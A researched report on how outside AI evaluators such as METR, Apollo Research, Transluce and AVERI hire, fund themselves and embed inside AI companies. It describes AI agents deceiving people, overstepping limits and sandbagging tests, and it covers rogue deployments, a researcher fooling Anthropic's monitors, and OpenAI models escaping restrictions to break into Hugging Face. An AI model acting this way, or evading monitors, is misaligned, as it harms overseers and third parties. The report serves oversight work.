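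ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for OpenAI to see whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-4 was ineffective at these tasks, but the testers could not give it extra training for them and did not have the final version.

The team announced its new name, METR, on 4 December 2023, according to the references in PrivacyTools' copy of its Wikipedia article. The name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)* describes it as a standalone nonprofit that the Alignment Research Center had incubated.

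An independent organisation has to run its own payroll and find its own recruits. METR advertised early on for a *Head of People* to oversee pay, benefits and staff retention, and for a *Technical Recruiter*, full-time or part-time, with a record of attracting AI specialists. Neither hire would test models, so growth in headcount can overstate growth in testing.

### Counting the staff

METR's early job adverts are better evidence of the skills it lacked than of its size. In one, METR sought engineers for its testing platform, a research assistant and a "human data lead" who would recruit and manage skilled contractors. As at Anthropic, an employee count therefore leaves out some of the people doing the work.

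A later online argument about METR's recruiting suggests a staff of roughly 28. One participant recognised "about half the names" on the staff list and gave 14 of them. The exchange probably took place in early 2026, since it describes a researcher who wrote METR's main report that May as a very recent arrival. Nobody in it was trying to count the staff, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several people.

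Business Insider's figure of 35, relayed by 金融界, is firmer, though it is unclear from the article whether it includes operations and policy staff. If both figures count the same kinds of staff, METR grew by about a quarter in roughly half a year. Some of that growth came from people who already worked with METR, which told donors in its June update that it had moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs.

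On 22 November, METR listed 33 staff on its website, 27 technical and 6 in operations. Two days later it listed 32, with two fewer in technical roles and one more in operations. People may have left and joined, or METR may have just edited the page. Neither total includes METR's leaders or policy staff. Adding only Barnes and METR's president, Chris Painter, gives 34 or 35, so METR was probably somewhat larger in November than in August, but it had not multiplied in size as Barnes wanted it to.

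### From testing one model to assessing a company

In July 2024 Barnes told Filan that METR was mostly evaluating capabilities. A lack of dangerous abilities was the main reason to think the models of that time were safe. She thought tests of alignment, or of whether people could keep a model under control, might matter more later.

A year later Barnes explained to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, how a capability test could fail. A model might recognise one of METR's published tests, reason that OpenAI wouldn't want it to look dangerous, and deliberately do a mediocre job. She thought this unlikely at the time, but worried that a weak model and a capable one underperforming on purpose would get the same score.

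METR was also running out of hard tasks. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even the new version as "nearly saturated". Longer tasks take longer to write and check, and a human expert may have to spend days on one to provide a comparison.

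In the same update, METR told donors that it was "currently investing heavily in hiring". Beyond studying what models can do, it was starting to study what they are likely to do in practice and whether they can tamper with their own tests. One idea was to build simulations so realistic that a model could not detect that it was being tested, though METR did not know if this was feasible.

METR brought these subjects together in its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used the models. METR wanted to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

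METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes how researchers tested what agents could do, using six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

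The researchers also collected cases of misbehaviour from company reports, private disclosures and METR's own tests. They graded each case by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

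To find out whether the companies would catch such behaviour, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. A model would have found the same attack much harder, because models still needed to reason in writing for hard tasks, and companies can read that reasoning.

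METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

A report of this kind needs more people than a test of one model, and people with different skills. They have to negotiate with four competing companies for confidential information, keep it secure, and decide how much weight to give a company's own account of its monitoring. METR also considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of each model at release, so it has reason to produce more of these reports. By the autumn, METR was publishing reviews of individual sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

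### The new posts

In one of its 2026 adverts, METR wrote that it wanted more engineers because many of its ambitions depended on running far more evaluations than it ever had. It had spent three months on the industry-wide assessment. Its tests already informed important decisions, but it did not run them with enough "scale, reliability, and speed" for companies or governments to write them into formal rules.

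METR had advertised for an infrastructure engineer in late March, according to its job data (METR, 2026). It also merged its researcher adverts into one and told earlier applicants that they need not apply again. One copy of the combined advert was mainly for an "Evaluation Execution" group. Another version, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, was for researchers on capabilities and monitoring, and for someone to lead the group studying alignment. METR wanted to find that leader before adding other researchers, so difficulty filling the post could delay several easier hires.

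Engineers can also make each researcher more productive. METR runs its tests on Hawk, a cloud platform it built for very large numbers of evaluations. It released the software for others, and at least one government unit has used it.

METR's access to company secrets made security more important. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others searched its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) found no sign that they had reached sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. In a more critical account, *METR DFIR Role*, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer (2026) estimates that the stolen key lost METR about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, during which nobody noticed.

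He was writing about METR's advert for a specialist in cyberforensics, which means reconstructing what happened in a computer system after an attack. METR had just published its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR's security update, five days after that report, was a reminder that it also had to defend its own systems. METR has a separate advert for a security engineer to do that.

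METR's June list of new staff also included an experienced chief operating officer, a former nonprofit founder, and others in operations and policy. By late November, METR had about one operations employee for every four technical staff. Its leaders also spend time on policy work. On 30 September, Painter testified at a Senate hearing on AI agent attacks. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he called it critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved.

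### Where the money comes from

METR got its first large institutional grant through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI.

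The British government's AI Security Institute is also on the list of donors. The two organisations look for similar researchers, so the institute is helping to fund a competitor for staff. This may still be a good use of the money if METR produces methods and findings that the institute's staff can use.

METR refuses money from frontier AI companies, and also any donation made by their employees or at those employees' direction. This rules out some of the people who know most about AI and have recently become rich from it. METR does use the companies' models for free. According to Ottenheimer, it used about $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR can pay its staff without the companies, but some of its research would be much more expensive if they withdrew their help.

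### Is there really a shortage?

Barnes told Business Insider that she would ideally make the team many times larger, and that METR could raise the money but could not find enough suitable people. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage already limited which questions METR could study, especially about how models reason, and wanted the field to be ten times its size.

METR struggles to hire partly because it is selective. According to METR's *Careers*, candidates may face a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. METR also normally expects technical staff to be in Berkeley, California, three to five days a week, which might rule out an otherwise qualified researcher with a family in London.

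METR has made some of this easier. According to an earlier description, its hiring process usually ended with a trial lasting a few weeks, which few people with a full-time job could manage. It also offers to sponsor a kind of US work visa that is exempt from the annual limit, so it can hire foreign researchers whom CAISI cannot. It has also looked beyond the usual applicants. 3Blue1Brown's *METR* contains a puzzle for viewers of the popular mathematics channel, who must either speed up a piece of code or cheat their way to a high score without an AI reviewer noticing.

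Pay is a harder problem. METR's top advertised salary at the start of August was $503,000, and it describes its base salaries as competitive with those of leading AI companies. But as a nonprofit, it has no shares to give. Painter acknowledged this when he said clearer regulation might persuade more company employees to join METR for a similar salary without equity. At Anthropic, whose value rose more than two-hundredfold between early 2023 and May 2026, shares could be worth far more than a salary. So when Barnes says money isn't the limit, she must mean that METR can afford its salaries, not that it could match a company's whole offer.

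The UK institute has around four times as many technical staff as METR, even though its normal salary ceiling of £145,000 is less than 40% of METR's top advertised salary and its staff also get no equity. But the institute recruits for a wider range of subjects, including biology and crime, and offers work close to government in a different city. METR needs people who can do original research on AI agents and are willing to live near San Francisco, where AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

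METR's report of strong interest from candidates, published only weeks before Barnes spoke to Business Insider, doesn't contradict her account of a shortage. METR might have plenty of good applicants for a handful of vacancies and still be unable to find another 70 or 100 people of the same standard. 80,000 Hours' *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* listed only four open roles in 2026, though one advert can cover several posts. Both METR and Barnes also had reasons for what they emphasised, since the report was written for donors, who like to hear that their money has attracted excellent people, and potential applicants would read the interview.

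METR probably cannot hire fast enough because too few people meet its standards, would work in Berkeley and would give up company shares. It could relax some of these conditions by opening another office or training less experienced staff. It has already hired some people straight from university, but its managers would have to give up some research time to teach more of them. The number of offers that candidates refuse, and their reasons, would show which condition matters most, but neither Barnes nor the June report gives them.

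New laws could worsen the shortage. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. METR spent about three months on its industry-wide assessment. If each round took as long, the same staff would spend about nine months of the year on evaluations, leaving about three for other research. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

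Painter is more optimistic and thinks the field could expand very quickly once the industry or a government sets clear rules. Regulation would give company employees a reason to believe that outside evaluators had real influence, and evaluators a steadier source of work. But the rules would probably take effect faster than anyone could train people to apply them.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing METR staff and other outside evaluators inside AI companies. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was "not sufficiently staffed" to be a real check on the company, and also questioned METR's independence. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Those ties are partly a result of the shortage of candidates, since METR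 and the companies recruit from the same small community.

### Whether METR draws people away from other safety work

If METR hires mainly from other safety organisations, its growth adds evaluators without adding much to the number of people working on AI safety. A METR staff member, writing in the online exchange that gave the earlier estimate of its size, thought that only about two or three current employees had been in full-time technical AI safety jobs before METR hired them. The staff member tracked this when hiring to avoid pulling people away from other good work.

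The participant who recognised half the staff list disagreed. Most of the 14 people named had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years, as students, research fellows, grantmakers or employees. The participant argued that without METR they would probably be working on a related project.

The METR staff member then went through the names. One person had joined partway through a theoretical computer science PhD, another straight from an undergraduate degree, and others from grantmaking or policy. The staff member counted four people who did qualify, though two were not typical cases and one was a researcher the critic had missed. The staff member wasn't sure about Thomas Kwa, whose profile lists work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and then several alignment projects before METR. That brings the total to four or five, so "two or three" was a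 little low even on METR's narrow definition. The staff member had already softened the original wording, calling it an overstatement.

METR and its critic were mostly measuring different losses. METR counted how many technical safety jobs its recruits had left, and the number was small. The critic was concerned with what recruits, both researchers and non-technical staff, would have done otherwise. A student who joins METR leaves no vacancy at another safety organisation but might have gone to work for one. The critic has the better case on this broader question, because people with years of involvement in AI safety were unlikely to leave the field just because METR had no job for them.

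The AI companies have hired far more people from the same pool than METR has. The METR staff member listed 30 researchers at Anthropic who had previously worked on safety elsewhere, and expected the list to contain about two mistakes. Other participants in the exchange agreed that Anthropic had taken more talent than METR.

Some of METR's later recruits fit the critic's description better than they fit METR's own. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was also on METR's staff list in November. Their experience lets them contribute sooner than a new graduate could, but both were already working full-time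 on AI safety before METR hired them.

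## Apollo Research and other outside evaluators: paying for staff with grants, contracts and products

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator founded in London in 2023, specialises in studying scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It generally asks its clients to pay the market price, whereas METR takes no money from the AI companies whose models it tests. By mid-2026 Apollo had roughly as many staff as METR, and it had also become a company with investors and a product, a monitoring tool called Watcher.

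### From eight people to about 35

Apollo Research announced itself in May 2023 with a starting team of eight, led by Marius Hobbhahn. One of the eight had not yet joined, and another soon left. Apollo's funding appeal from that summer, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, lists six technical staff and a chief operating officer. Apollo told potential donors that it would probably have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it could raise the money.

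Apollo reached the bottom of that range. In its first annual review, Apollo Research (2024) reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one) in about eight months. Its *18-month update* (December 2024) reports five more full-time hires in six months but gives no total. If nobody left, Apollo had about 20 people at the end of 2024.

The next count comes from an Apollo Research job advert, *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate (Expression of Interest)*, for a role starting in the third quarter of 2026. Apollo described itself as a team of about 35 in London and the rest of Europe. It is unclear whether that figure includes contractors or the first employees in the United States, but growth from about 20 to about 35 is too large for such differences to explain. Apollo wanted the recruit to help it grow by at least another 50%, which would take it past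 50 people.

Apollo Research planned some of that growth for San Francisco. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced an office there with three people and a goal of more than ten by the end of the year. One of Apollo's early backers had seen its London base as an advantage, because Apollo could hire talented people there who would struggle to get a US visa. In San Francisco it has to compete with METR and the AI companies for the same candidates, though it offers to sponsor visas and transfer staff from London.

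Apollo also planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, mainly for policy work, but it may not have opened on time. Apollo's September job adverts refer to "both offices", meaning London and San Francisco, and its *About Apollo* mentions only the San Francisco opening. But the adverts were for technical posts, so Apollo might have had no reason to mention a small policy office in them.

### Living on grants

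Apollo began as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, an established nonprofit that received donations and handled legal matters on Apollo's behalf. The founders would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money. They considered selling audits, but thought that trying to maximise profits from them would create "obvious perverse incentives".

Apollo's largest early grant was $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to AI safety projects, gave about $500,000, and smaller donors gave less than $200,000 in total. Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year for each technical employee, including salary, computing power, visas and overheads. At that rate, the Open Philanthropy grant would pay for the whole team of seven or eight people for a year.

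In its first hiring round, in the second half of 2023, Apollo Research aimed to make two to four offers to evaluation researchers and one to three to interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. The numbers would vary "depending on funding and fit". Apollo wanted both kinds because it expected a sufficiently capable model to fool any test of its behaviour alone. Donations suited this plan because few customers would have paid for interpretability, which Apollo admitted wasn't yet useful on the most advanced models.

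Donors did not give enough to make the jobs competitive. According to Apollo's appeal, a software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000 to £420,000, not counting shares, which was more than Apollo's entire cost per employee. Apollo put its own salaries at between a half and a tenth of those at the leading companies, and its long-term aim was only to narrow the gap. A year later it reported that some candidates had gone to industry because it could not match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough. Experienced people were also wary of joining an organisation with only a few months' money in the bank.

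Apollo had trouble raising money partly because several donors assumed that someone else had already met its needs, or expected others to give more and so gave less. Apollo therefore also appealed on Manifund, a website where selected "regrantors" distribute other people's money. Two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, decided to give a combined $300,000.

Donations can create conflicts of interest too. Hubinger disclosed that he had mentored Hobbhahn, and Hubinger later led Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR's donation rules would exclude a grant from someone in that job. Hubinger also worried that Apollo might grow too fast and might not get access to leading models, in which case its researchers could do more good inside an AI company. Apollo replied that it had more experiments than people to run them, and that it could pause after a hiring round. The worry about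 access had faded by late 2024, when Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

In December 2024 Apollo's leaders were still spending time on fundraising that they would otherwise have spent on research and management. Apollo was keeping about nine months' spending in reserve and looking for donors who would regularly commit at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700, which brings the funder's two grants to $3.7 million. Even at Apollo's 2023 cost estimate, a team of 35 would cost about $7 million a year, so the two grants would last little more than six months. Other donors could have covered some of the difference, but Apollo's costs were outgrowing the grants it had started with.

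### Charging for evaluations

By May 2024 Apollo already had two commercial contracts as well as seven sources of philanthropic money. The UK institute had contracted it to build tests for deception. Apollo had also red-teamed OpenAI's service for customising models and advised an AI company on its safety framework. By the end of 2024 it had income from governments and frontier AI companies, and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

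Apollo Research argues that it should charge for evaluations because evaluation should become an established industry with fairly paid evaluators. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four related rules. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on an evaluation's result. It accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company must stay out of evaluations of it, and Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

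These rules prevent a company from buying a particular result, but an evaluator may still worry about the next contract. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so losing one as a client could cost Apollo several salaries, and its managers would know this without being threatened. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's support for "a diverse group of qualified assessor organizations". Having more evaluators makes it more likely that one of them will catch a problem, but it also gives OpenAI more choice about whom to invite back.

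METR could lose its free access to models in the same way, but Apollo could lose its fees as well as its access. However, Apollo's contracts with several competing companies and with governments make it less dependent on any one of them, and a paying client has to take the cost of the evaluator's time into account.

Paid testing also requires different employees, because a company about to release a model needs results within days or weeks, while a donor can wait a year for an interpretability paper. In December 2025 Apollo Research (2025) advertised for an "Evals Engineer" to run a campaign of tests every couple of weeks on models from the major labs. It wanted someone who enjoyed speeding up test pipelines and extracting findings from data quickly. Apollo was also recruiting software engineers to build internal tools, which it said had greatly sped up its evaluations.

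The same round included Apollo's first full-time legal post, a manager to build its legal and compliance work across Britain, the United States and the European Union. It also included Apollo's first specialist in Washington to handle relations with US intelligence agencies. Neither would run tests, but an evaluator with confidential contracts in several countries needs people to negotiate them and make sure it meets their terms. Apollo was still hiring research scientists and engineers, and told them that it chose its own research agenda and decided what to publish.

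Contracts can strain a small staff. Six Apollo employees are due to spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is around a sixth of the mid-2026 team. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources.

### Investors and a new legal form

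On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. It had considered this from the start, and in mid-2023 it planned to convert within a year, partly to grow faster and partly in case philanthropic funding fell short. At the end of 2024 it was instead preparing to leave Rethink Priorities with the help of a newly recognised American nonprofit.

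Apollo said it made the change because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and it doubted that a nonprofit could meet that demand at scale. It also thought the response to AI risk had to become much larger, and expected safety to be a large market that it could help shape. These reasons fit its history, since after three years of fundraising it had good researchers but uncompetitive pay, and its leaders were often busy looking for money.

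Investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y bought into the new company to fund its product work. Apollo said it had more offers of investment than it could accept, but did not disclose the total. Philanthropy would continue to support its governance team and some research. Apollo also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to keep, then paid the nonprofit the assessed price. Donors had funded that work, so a lower price would have let shareholders profit from their gifts.

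To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who may put the mission before other considerations. They must be independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's three official advisers since 2024. He knows the work well, but he is less of an outsider than someone with no previous connection to Apollo. The other two directors can also outvote him.

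Marcus Abramovitch, another regrantor, had told Apollo in 2023 that he would rather it be a nonprofit than a company selling audits and red-teaming. The case for his view is that an evaluator that has to produce a return for investors may take on profitable work from which the public learns little. Apollo's answer is that the public also learns little from a nonprofit with too few staff to test the models. The years Apollo spent turning away or losing candidates support that answer, but they don't show that investors will be patient when research and sales conflict.

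The change came with new research priorities. In its May 2026 update, Apollo put the "science of scheming", the study of how scheming might arise in future models, ahead of evaluating current ones. It reasoned that it couldn't predict what the next generation would do from tests of today's models. It was hiring for both kinds of work in London and San Francisco, and for a new monitoring team split between research and product. The update describes no interpretability team, although that had been one of Apollo's two main groups when grants funded it.

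### Watcher and the people who build it

Apollo Research introduced Watcher in February 2026 in response to the spread of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). An agent can delete data or publish a password faster than its user can read what it is doing. Before each action runs, Watcher compares it with what the user asked for. It blocks risky actions, gives a reason, and keeps a record for the customer's security team, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*.

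Watcher grew out of the company's research. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* (2026), the team tuned the tool using tens of thousands of records of real coding agents at work and more than 40 types of failure. Customers' use of Watcher could in turn improve the research, because a monitor on real work catches mistakes and deception that nobody staged, so there is no test for the model to recognise. Apollo intends to publish reports based on such data.

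Watcher is a less proven source of income. Apollo offers it free to anyone who signs up and invites teams that want to run it on their own servers to get in touch. Unless larger customers are already paying substantial sums, Watcher has so far supported jobs mainly by attracting investment, and those jobs will eventually depend on sales.

By September, product work made up a large part of Apollo's recruiting. It wanted an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a product security engineer and a "forward deployed engineer", who usually works directly with customers to fit a product to their systems. Of the five other posts in the same round, three were for research on controlling and attacking AI agents, including an AI red team engineer, and two were for protecting Apollo's own systems. Applicants did not need a formal background in AI safety, so Apollo could recruit from the software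 and security industries as well as the small community from which METR draws. Apollo said its main obstacle in monitoring was a lack of people, whereas in 2023 it had said its main obstacle was a lack of money.

None of the nine posts was for running evaluation campaigns. Apollo may simply have filled its evaluation roles already, since it had advertised one nine months earlier and was seeking evaluators in May. But the round does show that when an evaluation organization also has a product, its headcount includes people who don't do evaluations. If Apollo reaches 50 people and a third of them build or sell Watcher, it will have fewer evaluators than a nonprofit of 40 that only does evaluations.

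Watcher also complicates Apollo's position as an independent judge. The tool is worth more to customers who believe that coding agents are dangerous, so Apollo can profit from its own alarming findings. For example, it has red-teamed the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent and considers the exercise a success. The findings may be correct and useful to Anthropic, but they are also good publicity for Apollo's separate monitor for the same agent. Testing contracts create the opposite pressure, because an evaluator might be tempted to go easy on a client. The two pressures don't cancel out, because they affect different findings and readers can't tell how strong either is.

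Apollo has tried to limit the problem by setting up the product team as a separate arm, but Hobbhahn is still chief executive of the whole company. Apollo's website also lists him under "Monitoring & Product", while Alexander Meinke heads research.

A harder conflict would arise if a frontier AI company became a major Watcher customer. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter calling for organisations that place evaluators inside AI companies to have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies. Apollo could sell Watcher to banks and still meet this condition. But in January it said its first customers would be companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, a description that fits OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo's published conflict-of-interest rules cover grants and investments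 from companies it evaluates, but not product sales to them.

### Transluce and AVERI

Transluce, an American nonprofit research lab, also makes software, but it does so to support its own research and that of other overseers, whereas Apollo set up its product arm to build a business. Transluce studies model behaviour, including rogue agents, manipulation and risks to children. It describes its tools as open and accessible. The main one, Docent, helps people analyse what AI agents have done.

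Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for its six-week project at OpenAI, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. As at METR, this removes the fear of losing a fee, but Transluce must pay its researchers from other sources while they examine OpenAI's tests. A nonprofit can afford that for six weeks. If several companies want evaluators on site all year, its donors will have to pay for many more people, or it will have to reconsider refusing payment.

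Miles Brundage founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, after leaving OpenAI. It tries to protect its independence partly through the design of its tests. In 2026 it tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's inner workings. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a protected computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

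Hiding the questions prevents a company from preparing its model for them, whoever is paying the evaluator. The method also requires engineers with skills in encryption and secure hardware, which Apollo did not need for its first interpretability experiments. But it doesn't ensure that the findings are published. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

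## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies in autumn 2026

AVERI had tested Gemini without seeing the model's inner workings, but in autumn 2026 other outside evaluators moved into AI companies' offices. Six METR staff started work at Anthropic in October, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and Transluce. An embedded team can examine both a company's models and how the company uses and supervises them. The work occupies several people for weeks or months, and most evaluation organisations have few to spare.

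### Why testing finished models was not enough

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models had got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attack exposed a gap in outside evaluation. Evaluators had mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. This let them measure a model's abilities, but not whether the company's own monitoring and containment would stop the model from misusing them.

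Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo charges for evaluations, so it stands to gain from this argument. But METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, had reached a similar view in its May report on four companies.

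The investigation of the attack showed that outsiders could do little at short notice. METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The only earlier embedded assessment was in March, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors.

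Both companies then promised much more in September. In an essay quoted by Gyges, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

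### The accord and the laws

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company would set up "robust internal controls", bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked, and create a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already doing some of this.

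The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. Trump also planned to appoint someone to oversee the agreement and a committee of about ten to oversee the whole effort. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that its scope and enforcement were still unclear on the day of the agreement. The text leaves room for later laws.

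The accord allows auditors to assess controls with or without red-teaming. METR's researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by trying to fool them, while a consultancy might read the company's records and interview its managers. The accord's effect on hiring therefore depends on which kind of auditor the companies choose.

Legislators have gone further in some places. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Its appendix, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, says signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This creates paid work, though a company can meet the requirement by hiring a firm for a few weeks per model. The Code also makes an exception for a company that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage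 of evaluators weakens the requirement.

California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under this law. A developer that did very little outside testing could comply by describing that testing accurately. The law doesn't require companies to create any posts for outside evaluators, but it may encourage them to use evaluators, since their competitors' frameworks are public.

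Illinois's newer law, SB 315, contains much the same duty to describe outside assessment. It also requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. These audits provide steady work, but lawyers and accountants could do much of it without attacking a model, because auditors check whether the company has met the law's requirements. The Massachusetts bill on catastrophic-risk evaluations would create more jobs for technical evaluators.

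None of the rules in force gives outside evaluators a desk inside a company. METR, Apollo and Transluce each had to negotiate for one.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* for the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

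Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to evaluators, who tell the public their conclusions. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks, whose right of entry comes from a statute. Gyges had already objected to that comparison when Amodei made it in September, pointing out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

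Within three weeks, the arrangement produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that it had been overruled and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

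Anthropic does not seem to have used its redactions to hide unfavourable findings. The report alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have read it differently cannot examine it. Readers have to rely on the judgement of six people, so it matters who those people are and whom they might want to work for next.

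Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Both get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

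### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Eight weeks later it named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, as assessors.

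Six Apollo Research staff are to spend four months looking for subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal it if they did. In the first stage, Apollo gets selected models, including unreleased ones, along with versions saved during training, training data and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo plans two public reports.

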